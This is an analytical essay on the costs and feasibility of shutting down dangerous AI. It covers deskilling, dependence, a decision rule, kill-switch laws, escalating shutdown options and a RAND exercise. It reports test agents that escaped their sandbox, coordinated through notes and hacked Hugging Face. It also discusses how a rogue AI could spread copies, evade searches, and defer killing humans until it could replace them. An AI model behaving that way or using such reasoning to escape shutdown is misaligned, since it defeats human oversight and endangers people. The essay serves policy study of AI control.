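The first claim is plausible for most businesses, but regulation can greatly slow delegation. Autopilots have existed for about a century, and airliners still carry two pilots because regulators require it. Lift operators had no such protection and have almost disappeared. American utilities are also delegating slowly for now, because they hesitate to deploy AI whose outputs nobody can audit.

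There is decent evidence that people lose skills when they use automation, though the losses in the best studies are partial. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It compares examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. The doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

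The study wasn't a randomised trial, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients might explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, it appeared within months. But the doctors still found growths about four fifths as often as before, so switching the AI off would have made care worse without ending it.

Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually took away the automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a computer map or working out that an instrument had failed. A grid operator might similarly remember how to call a power station but no longer have a good sense of which one to call.

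People who start their careers with AI may never learn the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the programmers with the assistant scored about 50 per cent and the others about 67 per cent.

None of these studies shows a loss of skill as complete as the one in Forster's story, where nobody understands the Machine. A loss that complete would probably take decades, as experienced staff retired and their employers trained nobody to replace them. It can also be avoided. Airlines, for example, make pilots practise emergencies in simulators because normal flights give them so little practice.

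Old equipment can disappear faster than old skills. Britain's telephone companies are closing the analogue network, which powers simple phones through its own lines, so they work in a blackout. The internet-based replacements need electricity in the home. The companies meant to finish by the end of 2025 but moved the deadline to January 2027, largely because of worries about elderly and disabled people whose emergency alarms used the old lines. The delay gave the companies more time to protect these people, but they are still closing the network.

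### How much AI runs in 2026

The third claim, that shutting AI down becomes more damaging, is the hardest to test because widespread use of AI doesn't prove that society depends on it. Society depends on AI only where it makes decisions that nobody else could make in time.

The electric grid mostly does not depend on AI to keep running, because utilities still use AI mainly to support people's decisions. A utility that lost its AI forecasts would need to hold more spare generation, which would cost money, but it would not necessarily have a blackout.

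Banks use AI more widely. In a 2024 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75 per cent of firms used AI. Just over half of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. Firms rated most of their uses as having little material importance, but some of the others would be hard to switch off quickly. A bank that switched off its fraud detection, for example, would have to block many honest payments or let more fraudulent ones through.

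American regulators have authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans. A doctor normally makes the diagnosis, so a hospital without the software would read scans more slowly and perhaps less accurately. Losing the software for a long time could cause deaths, especially in hospitals that had cut the number of radiologists, but it would be much less serious than losing electricity.

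Logistics may be further along in its dependence on AI. Amazon announced in 2025 that it had a million warehouse robots and a new AI model to direct them, which it expected to make their journeys about 10 per cent more efficient. If Amazon turned off the new model, it could presumably return to the earlier software and lose the 10 per cent gain. Turning off all the software that moves the robots would stop the warehouses, because people can't easily do the work in buildings designed around machines.

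The figures for finance and logistics are a year or two old, and firms have probably delegated more to AI since then. Still, it seems that society in 2026 would not collapse if it lost its AI models but kept its ordinary computers. The argument is more convincing as a forecast, or as a description of a few firms and services, than as an account of what would happen if governments halted the most advanced models tomorrow.

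### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Suppose that the forecast comes true, and that a shutdown would kill people. It might still be worth doing. A simple rule compares the lives it would save with the lives it would cost:

p × q × L > C

Here p is the chance that the AI will cause a catastrophe if it keeps running, q is the chance that a shutdown would prevent the catastrophe, L is the number of lives at stake and C is the number of people the shutdown would kill.

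The rule follows from comparing expected deaths. If nobody acts, expected deaths are p × L. If people shut the AI down, C people die and the catastrophe still has a p × (1 − q) chance of happening, so expected deaths are C + p × (1 − q) × L. Shutting the AI down therefore results in fewer expected deaths when p × q × L is greater than C.

If the AI could kill all 8 billion people, the break-even values of p are as follows.

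| Deaths from the shutdown (C) | p needed if the shutdown is sure to work (q = 1) | p needed if it works half the time (q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0125% | 0.025% |
| 7.5 million | 0.09% | 0.19% |
| 800 million | 10% | 20% |
| 4 billion | 50% | 100% |

The second row applies Puerto Rico's death rate after Hurricane Maria to the world's population. When a shutdown might fail, the rule overstates the harm of acting because it counts some people twice, as victims of both the shutdown and the catastrophe that happens anyway. Correcting for this lowers the 20 per cent in the table to about 18 per cent, and the 100 per cent to about 67 per cent.

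On these numbers, even a shutdown that kills many people is often justified. A government that is sure the shutdown would work should accept a million deaths if it thinks the chance that the AI will kill everyone is more than 1 in 8,000. For 800 million deaths, which could only come from something like a long loss of electricity in much of the world, the threshold is 10 per cent. The argument that a shutdown would do too much harm is strongest in the last row, where the shutdown would kill half of humanity and has only an even chance of working. Even after the correction, such a shutdown saves lives on average only if the chance of catastrophe is above about two thirds.

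The harm a shutdown would do is also a stronger reason against it when the threat is smaller. Suppose that an AI could kill 10,000 people by sabotaging a region's water supply, and that shutting it down would kill 1,000 hospital patients. Even if the shutdown were sure to work, it would be expected to save more lives than it took only if p, the probability of the attack, were above 10 per cent. That is hard to establish when the only evidence is a strange log entry.

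*Superintelligence Strategy* gives a historical example of how little risk people have sometimes accepted. Before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton decided that the chance of igniting the atmosphere should be no higher than three in a million. In a population of 8 billion, that risk amounts to 24,000 expected deaths. Someone who accepted no more risk than that from an AI would shut it down even if the shutdown killed up to 24,000 people. But Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that competing governments would accept a 10 per cent or higher chance of losing control if they thought the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

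The rule doesn't cover an AI that takes control without killing anyone, unless people decide how many deaths to count that as. It also ignores future generations. People who count everyone who might ever live will want a much larger L, which would justify enormous sacrifices to remove tiny risks. Many people would see that as a reason to distrust the rule, and they have a point even when L is 8 billion. If a government killed a million people to remove a 1 in 8,000 risk, there would be a 7,999 in 8,000 chance that the disaster would not have happened anyway.

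### Doubt, delay and unequal burdens

When an AI threatens everyone, the harm from shutting it down will often be less of an obstacle than it first seems. Officials may still refuse to act because they don't know how likely the catastrophe is, because they think they can wait, or because the people who would die in the shutdown are their own citizens.

Operators deciding whether to switch off an AI system would be very unsure how dangerous it was. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. But operators couldn't work out from that survey what a particular system's odd behaviour meant. Two reasonable advisers could look at the same evidence and reach very different estimates of the risk. If shutting the system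 down would kill a million people, an adviser who put the risk at 1 per cent would still want to do it, while one who put it at 0.001 per cent would be appalled by the idea.

False alarms make the problem worse. If only one alarm in 10,000 is real, a shutdown that kills a million people isn't worth it unless the operators can tell the real alarm from the others. If a shutdown killed nobody, it would be worth trying after every alarm, at least as far as lives are concerned.

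Druzin and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which governments shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious harm. The principle gives a good reason to regulate AI early, while doing so does little harm, but it is less helpful once a shutdown would itself kill many people. Shutting AI down and leaving it on would then both threaten serious harm, and caution could justify either. Druzin and colleagues quote critics who make a similar complaint, that the principle ends up "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between".

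Officials who wait may learn more about p, but in the meantime a shutdown can become deadlier and less likely to work. Suppose a shutdown today would have a 90 per cent chance of working and would kill a million people. By next year the AI has spread to more places and more services rely on it, so a shutdown would have a 50 per cent chance of working and would kill 10 million. The break-even value of p would rise 18-fold, from about 0.014 per cent to 0.25 per cent, so officials would need much stronger evidence to justify a shutdown next year than they do today.

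Sienicki and Sienicki divide an intervention into detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting, and they add that people can intervene before they have a complete explanation. In practice people often wait, even when shutting something down is unlikely to kill anyone. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, in October 2018, the American aviation regulator estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second crash followed within five months. The two crashes killed 346 people, as Hendrycks and colleagues note. Airlines had other aircraft, so grounding the MAX earlier would have cost them money and led to cancelled flights, but it would probably have caused few deaths, if any.

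A shutdown may also harm different people from those it protects. Suppose that an AI threatens the whole world and that one country of 80 million people can stop it, but a million of its own people would die as a result. For the world as a whole, the shutdown is worth it if p is above 0.0125 per cent. If the country's government counts only its own citizens, L is 80 million and p has to be above 1.25 per cent, 100 times higher. The government might hope that another country will act first. Within the country, the people most likely to die would be the sick, the old and the poor, who would have little say in the decision.

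Governments sometimes shut down technology that society relies on, despite the harm this causes. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors, which had produced nearly a third of its electricity. Power companies imported more fossil fuel, and electricity prices went up. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated that the higher prices led people to use less heating, which caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014.

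The Japanese case is evidence against the fourth claim, that decision-makers will refuse a shutdown if it would do great harm. But it was easier than an AI shutdown might be. People had just watched reactors melt down on television, other power stations could replace most of the lost supply, and the deaths were scattered among unidentifiable people in cold homes. A government would find it much harder to switch off an AI before any disaster had happened, if the deaths would be concentrated in its hospitals.

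### What the law asked developers to weigh

California's legislature tried to address this problem in SB 1047, a 2024 bill on advanced AI models. Under the clauses that Druzin and colleagues quote, developers could not have begun training a covered model until they were able to shut it down fully and promptly. When shutting one down, they would have had to "take into account, as appropriate" the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

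The clause on infrastructure makes sense, since a company could kill people by cutting off a hospital without warning. But it set no standard for how much disruption would be too much, so developers could have used it to justify either a slow, orderly shutdown out of caution or no shutdown at all to protect revenue. A developer also often doesn't know which of its customers' customers run essential services on its model, so it would have been guessing at C unless it had asked them beforehand.

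The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able, as appropriate, to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. A chatbot could simply be switched off, but to stop safely, an AI that balances a power grid would have to hand control to something else. A stop button would therefore be of little use unless a working replacement was ready.

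### The pauses and outages so far

AI companies halted several of their most advanced systems in 2026. These cases are some evidence about whether companies are willing to halt their systems, but little evidence about whether society could cope if they did.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after finding that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use (such as browsing the web or running programs) for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported. A few days later, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its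 next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

These pauses delayed OpenAI and probably cost it money in a very competitive industry, so they count against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible. But the models had not been released, so no hospital or bank depended on them, and customers didn't lose anything they already had. C in the decision rule was therefore close to zero, and even a small chance of serious harm was a good enough reason to stop.

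A pause in tool use could be a tougher test if it applied to paying customers. They could still ask the model questions, but it could no longer update a database, place an order or send a command to a machine. These tasks make organisations dependent on AI agents, and an organisation that had dismissed the staff who used to do them would notice the pause within hours.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, is more informative because people were already using the model. For about 18 days, companies that had built products around it had to test and adjust a replacement or wait. Switching can be expensive, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. But a city that lost power for that long would have seen deaths, whereas most users of the model could move to a different one, and those who couldn't still had electricity,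 water and the rest of their software.

Accidental outages are a different test of how disruptive losing AI would be, because users get no warning. ChatGPT failed for many people for much of 10 June 2025, which for most of them meant slower work and some irritation. Future outages may be more disruptive, because organisations are only beginning to give AI agents continuous control over important work. An outage of a few hours also provides little evidence of what would happen if the AI never came back.

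### Could people just use another model?

The best objection to the argument is that AI models are replaceable. A city can't easily replace its power grid, but a company can often switch AI suppliers by changing a few lines of code and then spending some days or weeks fixing what breaks. If the newest model is dangerous, people can go back to last year's and lose only the improvements made since, which might be quite small for routine work such as sorting forms. On this view, people could depend on AI in general and still be free to shut down any particular model.

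This is probably right about a single faulty model today. It is less convincing if several suppliers fail at once, which has already happened. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity all went down on the same morning. TechCrunch suggested that people who couldn't reach ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users.

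A hypothetical example shows how the first kind of failure could happen. Suppose three suppliers each handle a third of all AI work, and each has enough computers to handle 20 per cent more than usual. If one shuts down, the other two can take on only 40 per cent of its work. They can take on the remaining 60 per cent only by dropping less important users. Unless hospitals have priority, they will have to compete for computers with less important users, such as people who want help with homework.

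Suppliers also share customers and equipment. In the British survey of financial firms, the three largest suppliers of AI models accounted for 44 per cent of the model suppliers that firms named, and the three largest cloud companies for 73 per cent of the cloud suppliers. A bank with contracts for two different models may find that both run in the same company's data centres. Sienicki and Sienicki warn about this kind of shared weakness, and because of it a bank learns less from counting its suppliers than from checking what each one depends on.

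The reason for shutting down one AI model may also apply to its replacement. Companies build new models on their own older ones and imitate their rivals, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, so a dangerous flaw in one model may well be present in others. A government that switched off one supplier's model because it had deceived its operators would want to know whether the alternatives did the same. If it couldn't tell, it would have to either trust them or switch them all off, which would leave hospitals or utilities that had planned to change supplier without AI.

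## How much would have to be switched off

A government that can't tell which AI systems are safe may feel it has to switch them all off. If it knows which system is dangerous and where that system runs, it can switch off far less. Engineers can stop an AI whose copies are all in one building by shutting down that building, but if copies could be anywhere, officials have to consider much larger shutdowns, which would harm more people and might still miss some copies.

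Proposals range from stopping one model to cutting off the electricity:

| What stops | Layer of dependence it hits | Who could order it | What they need to know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | AI | Its developer, or whoever runs a copy | Which model is responsible and who has copies |
| One data centre | AI, and any ordinary computing in the building | Its owner or operator, or a court | That the AI runs there and nowhere else |
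| One company or region | AI, and often websites, payments and business software | The company, or a government with the legal power | That no copies run at other companies or in other regions |
| All advanced AI chips | AI, while most ordinary computers keep working | Several governments acting together | Where the chips are, and that the AI can't manage without them |
| The internet | Computing and networks, and most AI services with them | Nobody worldwide; some governments within their own borders | That the AI needs the internet more than the people fighting it do |
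| The power grid | Electricity and industry, then nearly everything else | Governments and grid operators, each in their own territory | That the AI will run out of power before people run out of water and food |

Finding an AI can be very hard, but the size of the most capable models narrows the search. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about a terabyte if each parameter occupies one byte. A server with eight recent AI chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, can just about hold it, while a phone or an ordinary laptop can't. But a data centre with 100,000 of these chips has 12,500 such servers, and each could hold a copy. Investigators could rule out nearly all the world's computers and still have an enormous number left to search. Smaller, less capable models can run on much cheaper equipment.

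### One model or one data centre

Stopping one model is usually simple for the company that runs it. Staff close the service to customers, end the programs running it and restrict access to the weights, the files that hold the model's parameters. A company that has published the weights can't stop the model this way, because anyone who downloaded them can keep running it.

If the company doesn't know which model is at fault, or doubts that its software still obeys commands, it can shut down the whole data centre. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) call this "relatively technically straightforward" as long as the AI hasn't spread beyond data centres. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI, so they have no obvious reason to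 make the problem look easy.

Losing a data centre can disrupt many services that people rely on. In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data centre took 647 public systems offline, and many took weeks to restore. Switching off a data centre full of AI chips would do much less damage, because its customers would lose little besides access to AI.

Switching off an AI is harder if the owner refuses to cooperate. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut off an AI's electricity quickly. They consider a moderately dangerous system on hardware that investigators have already identified, the case where cutting the power would make the most sense. Officials would realistically have to go to court, and even if they won, the data centre might keep running on its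 own backup power.

Grid operators have some of the necessary equipment. Large data centres often have their own substations, so an operator could disconnect one without blacking out the homes nearby, and a 2025 Texas law requires big new ones to be ready for disconnection in a power shortage. But that law is meant to protect the grid. Officials who wanted to disconnect data centres to stop an AI would need a different law, passed before the emergency.

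### How OpenAI stopped its own agents

In July 2026 OpenAI had to shut down one of its models after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face. The tests measured hacking skills, and the agents should have had no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, when an agent left a note for other agents. Later that month, staff noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled the security problem in July didn't realise how important this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such warnings.

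On 4 July the agents overloaded a piece of internal software and it stopped working. OpenAI's security staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the software and let the tests resume, but did not stop the agents that had caused the damage. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company fixed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

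OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the order in which the company then shut things down:

| Date in July 2026 | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| 19 to 20 | The hacking test, along with much of the research computers' access to outside networks |
| By 23 | All reported work with the family of models responsible, whose weights it locked down |
| 25 | All training and running of the main model involved and of models derived from it |
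| 29 | One more version from the same family, which staff had only just identified |

After the alarm, OpenAI took about a day to block the test, four days to report that the model family was shut down, and ten days to find the last version, even though it was using its own computers and staff and needed no one's permission. Detection took even longer, with the alarm going off 68 days after the first note. By then the worst of the break-in had been over for six days, so the shutdown came too late to protect Hugging Face.

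The shutdown did little harm outside OpenAI. The company says the incident didn't affect its products or customers' data, and Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models on its site. People could still use ChatGPT throughout because the model at fault was unreleased. The effect on OpenAI itself was greater. It says that strengthening its security and checking its models afterwards, with some training on hold, came at significant cost and delayed its research.

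There is less independent evidence about the containment than about the attack. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The dates in the table therefore come from OpenAI alone. The agents were trying to pass a test. An AI trying to survive might have copied its weights to computers that OpenAI didn't own, in which case locking down all of OpenAI's files would not have stopped it.

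Switching off too much AI at once could also hinder the people responding to an attack. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, and the commercial AI models it first tried refused to help because the logs were full of real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on Hugging Face's own machines and finished in hours what would normally take days. If a government had switched off every AI model that week, Hugging Face would have taken longer to understand the attack.

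OpenAI has since told its staff to pause any activity that sets off one of the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If staff follow this rule, it would be a big improvement on July.

### One company or one region

A developer that can't tell which of its models share a dangerous flaw might have to shut them all down. Its customers would lose access to those models but could look for another supplier. Shutting down a cloud company would do more harm, because it also runs ordinary software for banks, shops and governments. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted messaging apps, British banks and the British tax authority's website for much of a day.

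Some people in the industry think that shutdowns this large are almost always a mistake. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at a software company, notes that a big organisation may run thousands of models and agents. It recommends cutting off one agent's access to particular systems and leaving everything else running. That is good advice when an office's scheduling agent starts deleting meetings, but it isn't enough against an AI that can find new ways in after losing its original access, as OpenAI's agents did within days.

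Several governments are considering giving officials the power to order a shutdown. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes three bills that members of the US Congress introduced between July and September 2026. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make developers restrict or shut down systems that could cause catastrophic damage. None had become law, and in September the Senate blocked an attempt to rush through another bill. Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check* reports that an independent member of Australia's parliament has introduced a bill that would require some advanced AI systems to have shutdown mechanisms, but it hasn't become law either.

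California's governor has proposed a more practical plan. As the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan* describes it, the state could order a company to disable a dangerous model, and the order would stay in force while the company appealed. Companies would have to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud suppliers and let independent experts test the procedures regularly. The state's own report says officials would struggle to disable models already running on other people's servers.

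The British government has rejected an emergency switch for dangerous AI, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would do little if people could still use or build it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a good objection when the AI runs abroad, since Britain can't switch off a data centre in Ohio, but a poor one when it runs in Britain, where no other government could act as quickly.

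In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) criticizes lawmakers for not yet making clear who would give a shutdown order, what it would cover and when it would be justified. Colgan and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that the proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. Both could be right, since an official with clear legal power to order a shutdown would still need to know where to send the engineers.

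### All advanced AI chips

If copies of a dangerous AI had spread among many data centres, or if nobody could tell which companies' models were safe, governments could try to switch off every advanced AI chip. This would end nearly all use of the most capable models but leave most ordinary computers running, so people would keep their phones, payments and hospital records. Society in 2026 could probably cope, though it would be expensive.

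The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Ownership of the chips is less concentrated, but a few countries still dominate. In a survey by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, cited by Barnett and colleagues, about 75 per cent of the AI computing power counted was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. The survey dates from early 2025 and probably covered less than a fifth of the world's total, so today's shares could be quite different.

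If those shares are roughly right, the American and Chinese governments could together reach about nine tenths of the world's AI computing power, but neither could reach that much alone. The remaining tenth would still matter, because if the world had 10 million advanced chips, a tenth of them could run 125,000 copies of the trillion-parameter model.

Officials also don't know where all the chips are. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Even 10,000 chips are enough for 1,250 untracked servers.

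Barnett and colleagues describe what governments would have to do to halt dangerous AI work everywhere and keep it halted. Inspectors would have to know where the chips are and monitor how data centres use them. Governments would also have to control the factories that make new chips and prevent model weights from leaking. If researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer chips, governments might have to restrict some of that research too.

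Barnett and colleagues also grade how ready each measure is. With existing technology, governments could start tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and checking that a factory has closed. Other measures don't yet have working prototypes, including chips that securely report their location and a way to monitor consumer computers. Most plans for a halt depend on at least some of these missing tools.

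One plan avoids many of these problems by stopping only the production of new AI chips, so nobody would lose a service they already had. Rival countries could check each other's compliance fairly easily, because chip factories are huge and fragile. Barnett and colleagues think that a halt could delay dangerous AI by decades if it happened soon enough, but they also cite forecasts that AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years. OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026 using chips that already existed, so a production freeze now would come too late to prevent some of the dangers.

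Most of the MIRI paper concerns a planned halt that might last for years, but its appendix covers emergencies. There, Barnett and colleagues' confidence about data centres does not extend to an AI that has spread to personal computers. They think finding every copy could then be very difficult or effectively impossible. They list shutting down parts of the power grid and using electromagnetic pulse weapons as ideas that need more research, and say it is unclear whether any shutdown would work.

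### The internet

An AI that has spread is much harder to stop because investigators have to find every copy. If they have a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, their chance of finding all of them is about 36 per cent with 20 copies (0.95²⁰) and 0.6 per cent with 100. This assumes the searches are independent. In practice, finding one copy might lead investigators to others, so the odds could be better. But any copies they miss can multiply. If the number of copies doubled every day, an AI that lost 99 per cent of them would be back to its original number within a week.

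A government might therefore want to cut the connections that let the copies spread and coordinate. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, considers a global internet shutdown as one of three extreme responses. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will, that officials have concluded it is an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government, and that the United States has to act alone and at short notice.

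Under those conditions he doubts that a global shutdown would work. The internet has no central switch. The United States could try to disrupt how large networks direct traffic to one another, but it would need control of nearly all the biggest network companies, many of which are abroad. Nobody could physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points, more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private links and satellites.

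Vermeer thinks disabling the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, might be more feasible. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Most name lookups would fail after about a day. But a capable AI could store the numerical addresses, which people find hard to remember, so this shutdown would probably do more to stop people from using the internet than to stop the AI.

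Any of these methods would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected computer and organise that work without the internet.

A government can do more within its own borders. In 2011, Egypt's government cut nearly the whole country off from the internet for five days by ordering a handful of providers to disconnect. A shutdown like that might stop an AI from reaching computers abroad, if officials acted before it had spread. They would need to be confident that the shutdown was necessary, because losing a network is itself dangerous. In July 2022, a faulty update at Rogers, one of Canada's biggest telecoms companies, cut off more than 12 million customers for most of a day. Debit payments failed across the country and some people couldn't reach the emergency services.

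### The power grid and electromagnetic pulses

Cutting off a whole country's electricity would affect all three layers of dependence, and it would harm people first. Most homes have no backup power and many water pumps have little, while large data centres usually have generators. If officials don't know which data centre the AI is using, a short blackout might not stop it, and one long enough to be sure of stopping it could kill millions of people.

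An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion in space would be even worse, because it could destroy equipment that people would need for the recovery. Vermeer includes this option because it is one of very few ways in which one country could quickly affect computers all over the world. He thinks it would make sense only if four things were true:

- The pulse would disable enough of the electronics that the AI depends on.
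- The United States had enough suitable weapons and could deliver them.
- The damage would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to keep fighting it.
- Other nuclear powers wouldn't mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

The first condition is highly uncertain, and nobody could test it fully without setting off a real electromagnetic pulse. Ordinary building materials block part of the energy, and big data centres may be especially well shielded. The third condition could fail if the AI had backups or protected robots, in which case people would have destroyed their own power and communications without stopping it.

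To illustrate the second condition, Vermeer supposes that one explosion covers 100,000 square kilometres strongly enough and that the pulses have to reach a tenth of the world's land:

150 million km² × 10% ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

The 10 per cent figure is arbitrary, and covering all land at the same strength would take 1,500. The calculation still shows that a global pulse attack would look like a full-scale nuclear war to every country watching, which makes the fourth condition very hard to meet. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable.

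He leaves out smaller measures, such as cutting power to data centres or isolating parts of a network, because he is looking only for options with global reach. He expects these measures to be important in any overall strategy, and he says that where officials know the targets, options such as cutting power to a group of data centres or to a region would probably be better than a pulse. His study is therefore evidence that people would have no good way to stop an AI that had already spread around the world. It doesn't show that they would be unable to switch off an AI in a known building, a task that MIRI's researchers call straightforward.

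### Using AI against AI

Vermeer's third option would leave the power and the internet on. Self-copying programs could fill up computers so that the rogue AI had nowhere to run, or a "hunter/killer" AI could search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has built them and he calls them highly speculative.

The programs that fill up computers wouldn't really spare people a shutdown. A server busy with useless calculations is no more use to a hospital than an unplugged one. If the programs spread as widely as the rogue AI, they could make much of the computing layer unusable. Vermeer suggests that designers might build them without an off switch, in case the AI found it.

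A hunter AI would do less damage if it worked. But it would need great freedom to adapt to beat a capable opponent, and people might lose control of it for the same reason. Its one real advantage would be that its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. The hunter would lose that advantage if a government had already switched off all the advanced chips, so officials would have to decide early which approach to take.

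*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. Vermeer's options all belong to the first group because they are attempts to regain control. For cases where that is impossible, Gruetzemacher recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that an AI nobody can remove has less to attack.

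### When officials don't know who is attacking

In each case so far, the government has known that it was fighting an AI. RAND tested what officials might do without that knowledge in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs, each with a different group. The exercise was designed for 10 to 16 people, who played senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president.

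In the first half, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries were reporting similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computers around the world, and had begun taking over factories. The agents didn't communicate, and nobody knew what their goals were.

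The players mainly discussed who was responsible for the attack, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter China from acting against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. Some steps made sense either way, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

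The players cared so much about resilience because they thought the agents had probably already damaged essential systems, perhaps beyond easy recovery. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. One group also realised it might not be able to trust its phones and computers while organising the response.

The scenario encouraged these conclusions. Its designers withheld the attacker's identity and chose water and power systems as targets, so the players were almost certain to discuss attribution and infrastructure. The designers also didn't test whether what the players asked for would have helped. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts, although 11 of the officials played together in the fourth run. The exercise is better evidence of what well-informed people would find they lacked than of what a real government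 would do.

Above all, the players lacked a way to shut down only part of the system. In every run, they wanted to switch off the riskiest machines and leave the others working, but they didn't know which machines those were, whether the government could turn them off, or what else would fail as a result. When they asked what to unplug first, the best they had was the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure, which names 16 entire sectors, including energy, water and food.

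## The argument that an AI cannot kill the people who maintain it

Some writers doubt that an AI would kill everyone, at least until it could manage without human workers, because killing the people who run power stations would cut off its own electricity. People who depend on AI systems for power and water have a similar problem, because they would hurt themselves by switching those systems off.

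### Murder as suicide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn that AI could cause human extinction, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, answered him in a blog post called *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. (TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly.) If everyone dropped dead tomorrow, the post points out, the AI would lose too. The argument has five premises:

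1. The AI has long-term goals.
2. It has to keep running to achieve them.
3. To keep running, it needs electricity, cooling and eventually new chips.
4. People supply all of these.
5. The AI can't be sure of supplying them itself until it has tried.

An AI that understood its situation would therefore put off killing everyone until it had built replacements for human workers and tested them.

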